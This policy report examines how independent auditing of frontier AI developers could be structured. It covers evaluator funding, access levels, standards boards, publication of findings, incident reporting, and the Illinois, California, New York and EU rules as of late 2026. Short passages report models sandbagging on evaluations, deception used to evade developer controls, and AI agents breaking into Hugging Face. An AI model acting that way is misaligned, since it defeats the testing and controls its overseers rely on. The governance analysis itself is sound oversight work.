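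Nobody has tested resident inspectors the way Duflo and colleagues tested pollution audits. NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* says they contribute directly to plant safety, but the agency is describing its own work. Inspectors also can't be more independent than the agency that employs them. UCS's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* criticises the commission's vote to let plants run their own security exercises while NRC staff only watch. The vote didn't concern resident inspectors, but it shows that a regulator can give up part of an inspection it has the legal power to carry out in full.

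METR's staff at Anthropic work on site and have much of the access that resident inspectors have at nuclear plants, but they lack the authority of a government agency. METR can only publish its views and can't order a shutdown, as the NRC can with a reactor. The NRC struggled to replace inspectors even though nuclear power had been in commercial use for about forty years, and AI evaluators have far fewer experienced people to recruit.

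## What safeguards are proposed for AI, and what would each prevent?

Most safeguards proposed for AI would take a decision away from the company being assessed, such as who evaluates it, what the evaluator sees or what the public gets to read. Federal rules do the same at nuclear plants, where inspectors can enter a reactor without the managers' consent. Several of the AI safeguards became law in Illinois, California and the European Union in 2026, though most of the American requirements haven't taken effect yet.

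### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A company that hires its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. To prevent this, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, and that an independent nonprofit choose the evaluators and pay them from it. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI. The largest companies were then each investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American corporations pay for financial audits. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

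The plan resembles the pollution audits in Gujarat, where plants could not choose their auditors or set the auditors' pay, but contributions to the AI fund would be voluntary. Suppose five companies contribute $30 million each. If one withdraws after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and its directors may be reluctant to choose a tough evaluator next time. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from threatening to withdraw their money.

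No American state has gone that far. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but each developer hires and pays its own auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it isn't clear whether consulting work for the developer or free use of its models would count. It also lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely. Illinois can charge large developers fees, but only to cover its costs of running the law. Using a similar fee to pay for the audits would be a fairly small legal change, and would make auditors more independent than the present rules do.

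Banning auditors from doing other business with the organizations they audit would also help. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies from other fields. Car-testing garages with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke emission limits. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold the company something else. But one study of reports written for takeover targets found that the hope of selling more services didn't lower the reports' quality.

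The evidence for rotating auditors is weaker. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before, but Raji and colleagues describe the research on compulsory rotation as mixed.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does not let AI companies choose who evaluates their models in the Commission's own tests. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. It must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone.

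In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) had asked for stricter rules on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Uuk wanted experts to be excluded automatically for conflicts of interest from the previous 12 months, but only from August 2028, because so few qualified people work outside the companies. Uuk also proposed that experts wait 12 months after their appointment before taking a job with any developer of general-purpose AI. The final regulation added a compulsory declaration of interests, as Uuk had requested, but no waiting period. It is stricter in one respect with the outside lawyers and technical advisers who read the Commission's evidence on a developer's behalf, because they must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer or a competitor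 within three years of the investigation.

A waiting period would deal with cases like that of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. It would also make evaluation a less attractive career, because the laboratories are the obvious next employers for evaluators.

### Seeing enough to judge

Even an evaluator chosen by lot and paid by the state would learn little from a few days of typing questions into a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for describing access, so that companies and evaluators can say exactly what access they mean.

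| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: examine all the model's inner workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

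Deeper access mainly helps evaluators miss fewer dangers. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its answers alone may not reveal this. Uuk cites METR's 2025 warning that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging". Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some evaluations last more than 20 working days.

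The scale is useful for tests of a model but fits the newer embedded evaluations poorly. For its assessment of research speed at Anthropic, METR had extensive internal data and interviews but never tried an unreleased model, so no single level describes its access. The levels also don't cover private conversations with staff. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of the accounting firm PwC's audits, which missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo may talk to freely creates a similar risk.

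The EU's rules on access are the strongest so far. The Commission may demand a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also order the developer to switch off logs that would track the Commission's tests. Without that power, a company could see the testers' questions and prepare the model for them. The rules were still a draft in March 2026 but have applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

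However, these powers apply only if the Commission decides to use them. A developer's ordinary outside evaluations come under the voluntary code of practice, which provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels of access match the code's three standards (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods), but a company could defend a reading that requires less access.

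Illinois gives auditors a right to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions against theft are understandable, but they would make a back-check difficult because a second auditor would have little record of how the first reached a conclusion.

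### Setting the standard and checking the auditors

In Illinois, auditors will mainly assess a developer against a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects model weights, but the developer chooses the thresholds and most of the precautions.

The Act requires developers to keep to their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one company promises "appropriate measures" if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and another promises not to release such a model until two outside teams have tried and failed to get that help from it. Almost anything would satisfy the first promise, but an auditor can check the second, so the second company is more likely to be penalized. Google's privacy assessments, which measured the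 company against its own goals, had the same problem.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue for a permanent board to set and revise auditing methods. They argue that fixed standards can do harm, because several inconsistent ones go out of date at once. In under a year, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT and then added image handling, so an audit standard designed for the original chatbot would have missed much of the later product. The board would have auditors examine the finished model, how the company develops its systems, and whether its staff take safety seriously. It would also give people harmed by AI systems a say.

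A standing board would prevent a company from choosing an obsolete test, but it would need protection from capture, because the companies with the most staff to send would have the same advantages as on Europe's standards committees. Flexible methods also make clear verdicts harder. Pymetrics' auditors could give one because the company had made a precise promise, but a question like "Do staff take safety seriously?" leaves much more room for a generous answer.

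Raji and colleagues also recommend an oversight board for AI auditors, like the one that inspects American accountants, with the power to set the scope of audits and discipline auditors who do them badly. They surveyed audit systems in other industries and found that every system that let the auditee choose and pay a third-party auditor also required the auditor to be accredited.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist, with no licence, register or disciplinary board. The big accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures but lack experience with advanced models. Specialist evaluators know the models but lack experience with that kind of audit, and many also have research relationships with the companies. The Malackowskis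 co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from such a profession, but the gap they describe is real. In the simple model of when auditors benefit from leniency, the Illinois requirement changes little, because the developer still chooses the auditor, nobody repeats the work, and no board can end a bad auditor's career.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also decide when to suspend them, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in a report. A company may pay market rates to the organisation that assesses it. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone who isn't on it from auditing compliance with state law, according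 to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 doesn't require any company to have an audit, so auditors have few guaranteed customers for now.

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed grading audits of leading AI companies by how much confidence they justify. Its four assurance levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This would make audit washing harder, because a company that claims to be independently audited would have to state the level, but it wouldn't stop a company from buying only the lowest level of audit.

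Governments could also do the most sensitive tests themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine oversight systems, including those for aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to be more involved where an industry was critical and a few firms dominated it. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of management and security.

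They estimate that a public body for the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees. Their comparison describes how other industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement catches the most problems. A public body also has only as much independence as its government allows.

### Getting the findings out

A good evaluation can still go unpublished or be published without its worst findings. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to control what they publish, but Illinois makes the developer responsible for releasing the auditor's report and a summary within 30 days. The developer may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, and it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. This power is narrower than Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment.

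However, the state receives only the redacted report, and the developer can withhold the same passages even if officials ask for access. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's attorney general see the unredacted report, according to a summary on LegiPlex. Protecting trade secrets from competitors is a weak reason to withhold a finding from the official who enforces the law.

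The EU has the reverse weakness, because the Commission can see almost everything but the regulation doesn't require it to publish what it finds. Uuk had recommended a public summary after each evaluation. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission used its access to run a serious test or only to exchange documents.

A legal "safe harbor" would protect researchers from lawsuits when they test a company's public products without its permission, as long as they follow agreed rules. It would not give them access to the company's records. Raji and colleagues list several independent researchers who faced legal trouble. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. California's 2025 expert report proposed a safe harbor, according to Mondaq's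 *California releases comprehensive report for AI governance*, but SB 813 doesn't include one.

Employees have some access, and California, New York and Illinois protect those who report certain dangers or breaches of the law. In Illinois, a developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing such a breach, and large developers must offer an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include someone in Tomek Korbak's former job at OpenAI. But the protection might not apply to an employee who only helps an outside evaluator understand some logs, since that doesn't report a breach, or to the evaluator, who isn't an employee.

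#### Reporting incidents

Compulsory incident reports would let regulators learn of failures that no evaluation had predicted. They could also expose weak audits. The reporting deadlines are short, but the definitions of an incident are narrow. In Illinois, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, is used to get round the developer's controls, and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue that a similar incident needn't be reported.

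Illinois will also accept reports from the public. Raji and colleagues found that complaints can be a useful signal. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems in their streets, and someone rejected by a hiring tool may not know there is anything to complain about. A reporting system would need to look for problems that people don't report.

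#### Liability and the duty to respond

Making auditors liable for false reports would discourage leniency, but it could also lead to narrower audits. SB 813 relies on suspension instead. Under the bill, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is also "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This should prevent a certificate from automatically winning the case for its holder. Judges may still give certificates too much weight, as they did with employers' grievance procedures, which were never legally conclusive either.

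These laws give people affected by AI systems a smaller role than the proposals would. California's agency must consult "as appropriate" and may choose among consumer groups, unions, companies and others. Its working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety, but a tenant or job applicant who has experienced an unfair system has no guaranteed place.

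The new American laws also don't require a company to respond to its auditor. In Illinois, the auditor must recommend improvements where they are needed and the developer must publish the report, but the developer doesn't have to say whether it will follow the advice. The EU requires large online platforms to explain why they reject an auditor's recommendation, and copying that rule would add little burden. It wouldn't guarantee a change, but a public refusal would give regulators and reporters a specific decision to investigate.

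### What the law requires in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on the most advanced models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that all three mainly target developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The laws address catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they do not safeguard bias audits.

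| Law | Position | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 2026 | None required | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025 | None required | 72 hours |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | None |
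| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission can test models or appoint experts | Set out in the code of practice |

An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The bill's backers dropped the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. Under the remaining approach, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes in its title, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

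In November 2026, California Governor Newsom's administration recommended that the state set the basic standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes an emergency power to shut down dangerous models. These proposals are not law, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A bill called the Assure Act would place outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). It would legally require the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered voluntarily.

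Penalties vary widely. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading laboratories the share would be much smaller. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

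There is no federal equivalent. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced models, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced one to protect AI whistleblowers. The law firm Crowell considers federal legislation unlikely in the near term, and says in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states have in effect set a national standard. The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws and relies on the voluntary White House pact. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, provided the federal law also required independent audits at least as strict.

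### What the industry says

The largest companies have supported some of these safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, which is easier to support because its audit will mostly compare a company with its own framework. OpenAI also supported California's two audit laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities. Many leading companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to support outside testing of their models. Company guidance, such as OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors, also helps, but the company can change it.

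The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both Californian audit laws. It argued that California would create its own system while national and international standards were still developing, so companies could face different rules in different places. SB 813 partly meets this objection by requiring the agency to accept audits done for similar laws elsewhere where practicable. Europe's experience suggests that international standards could take years to develop.

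Security is the most serious objection to deep access. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters would learn how to get around them. Someone who works for several laboratories might also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues propose temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and software that lets evaluators run tests on the weights but prevents them from copying them. Some of the more advanced tools aren't yet practical for very large models. Companies already trust thousands of employees with sensitive information, so the risk from a few additional, carefully vetted people is probably manageable. That risk would grow if every state and country sent its own team.

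*Cost* is a weaker objection for the leading laboratories. Even $50 million would be only 0.05% of a $100 billion investment. The larger burden may be on staff, since engineers have to set up access for evaluators and answer their questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. That would save time, but evaluators would then get much of their information from a single employee.

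The *shortage of evaluators* is harder to dismiss. If every large developer had to hire an auditor tomorrow, the same few organisations would do most of the audits, and a strict cooling-off rule would exclude many of their best people. But few people will train as auditors if no company has to hire one. A fixed future date, like 2028 in Illinois, gives firms a reason to hire and train people before audits become mandatory. It may also lead them to hire quickly and cheaply, so California's register would be more useful if it opened before the first Illinois audits rather than a year after them.

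### Which safeguard addresses which distortion

The evidence in the table comes mostly from outside AI. "Strong" means a randomised experiment, "moderate" means several studies that mostly agree, and "weak" means individual cases or reasoning. Even strong evidence from other fields may not apply to AI evaluations that another team can't easily repeat.

| Distortion | Safeguard aimed at it | Strength of the evidence |
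|---|---|---|
| The company declares itself exempt | A definition that outsiders can check | Weak: New York shows the problem, but nobody has tested the remedy |
| The scope leaves out the risky part | A law or standards board that sets the scope | Weak: cases such as HireVue's audit |
| The company picks a lenient evaluator | Assignment by a third party, pooled payment and back-checks | Strong for pollution audits in Gujarat, but only as a package |
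| The evaluator wants other work from the company | A ban on other business | Moderate: studies of accountants, garages and pay consultants, with one exception |
| The evaluator hopes for a job there | A cooling-off period | Weak: the incentive is clear, its effect on AI evaluations unmeasured |
| The evaluator grows too friendly | Rotation | Mixed: familiarity makes auditors lenient, but new ones know less |
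| The company withholds evidence | A legal right of access, with logging switched off | Weak for AI: good technical reasons, but the EU's powers are new |
| The company or evaluator picks a flattering measure | A plan registered in advance, or a fixed public standard | Weak to moderate: registers expose changes to drug trials, but their effect on bias is uncertain |
| The auditor is careless or unqualified | Accreditation and inspection of auditors | Mixed: inspections identify weak accountants, but may not improve American audits much |
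| The company cuts the worst findings | Publication rights, and the full report for the regulator | Weak: pymetrics' contract and METR's public criticism are encouraging cases |
| Staff or outside researchers keep quiet | Whistleblower protection and a safe harbor | Weak: cases show the need, not the effect |
| Nobody acts on the result | A duty to respond, backed by penalties | Weak to moderate: in Gujarat the worst polluters, who faced the most severe penalties, cleaned up most |
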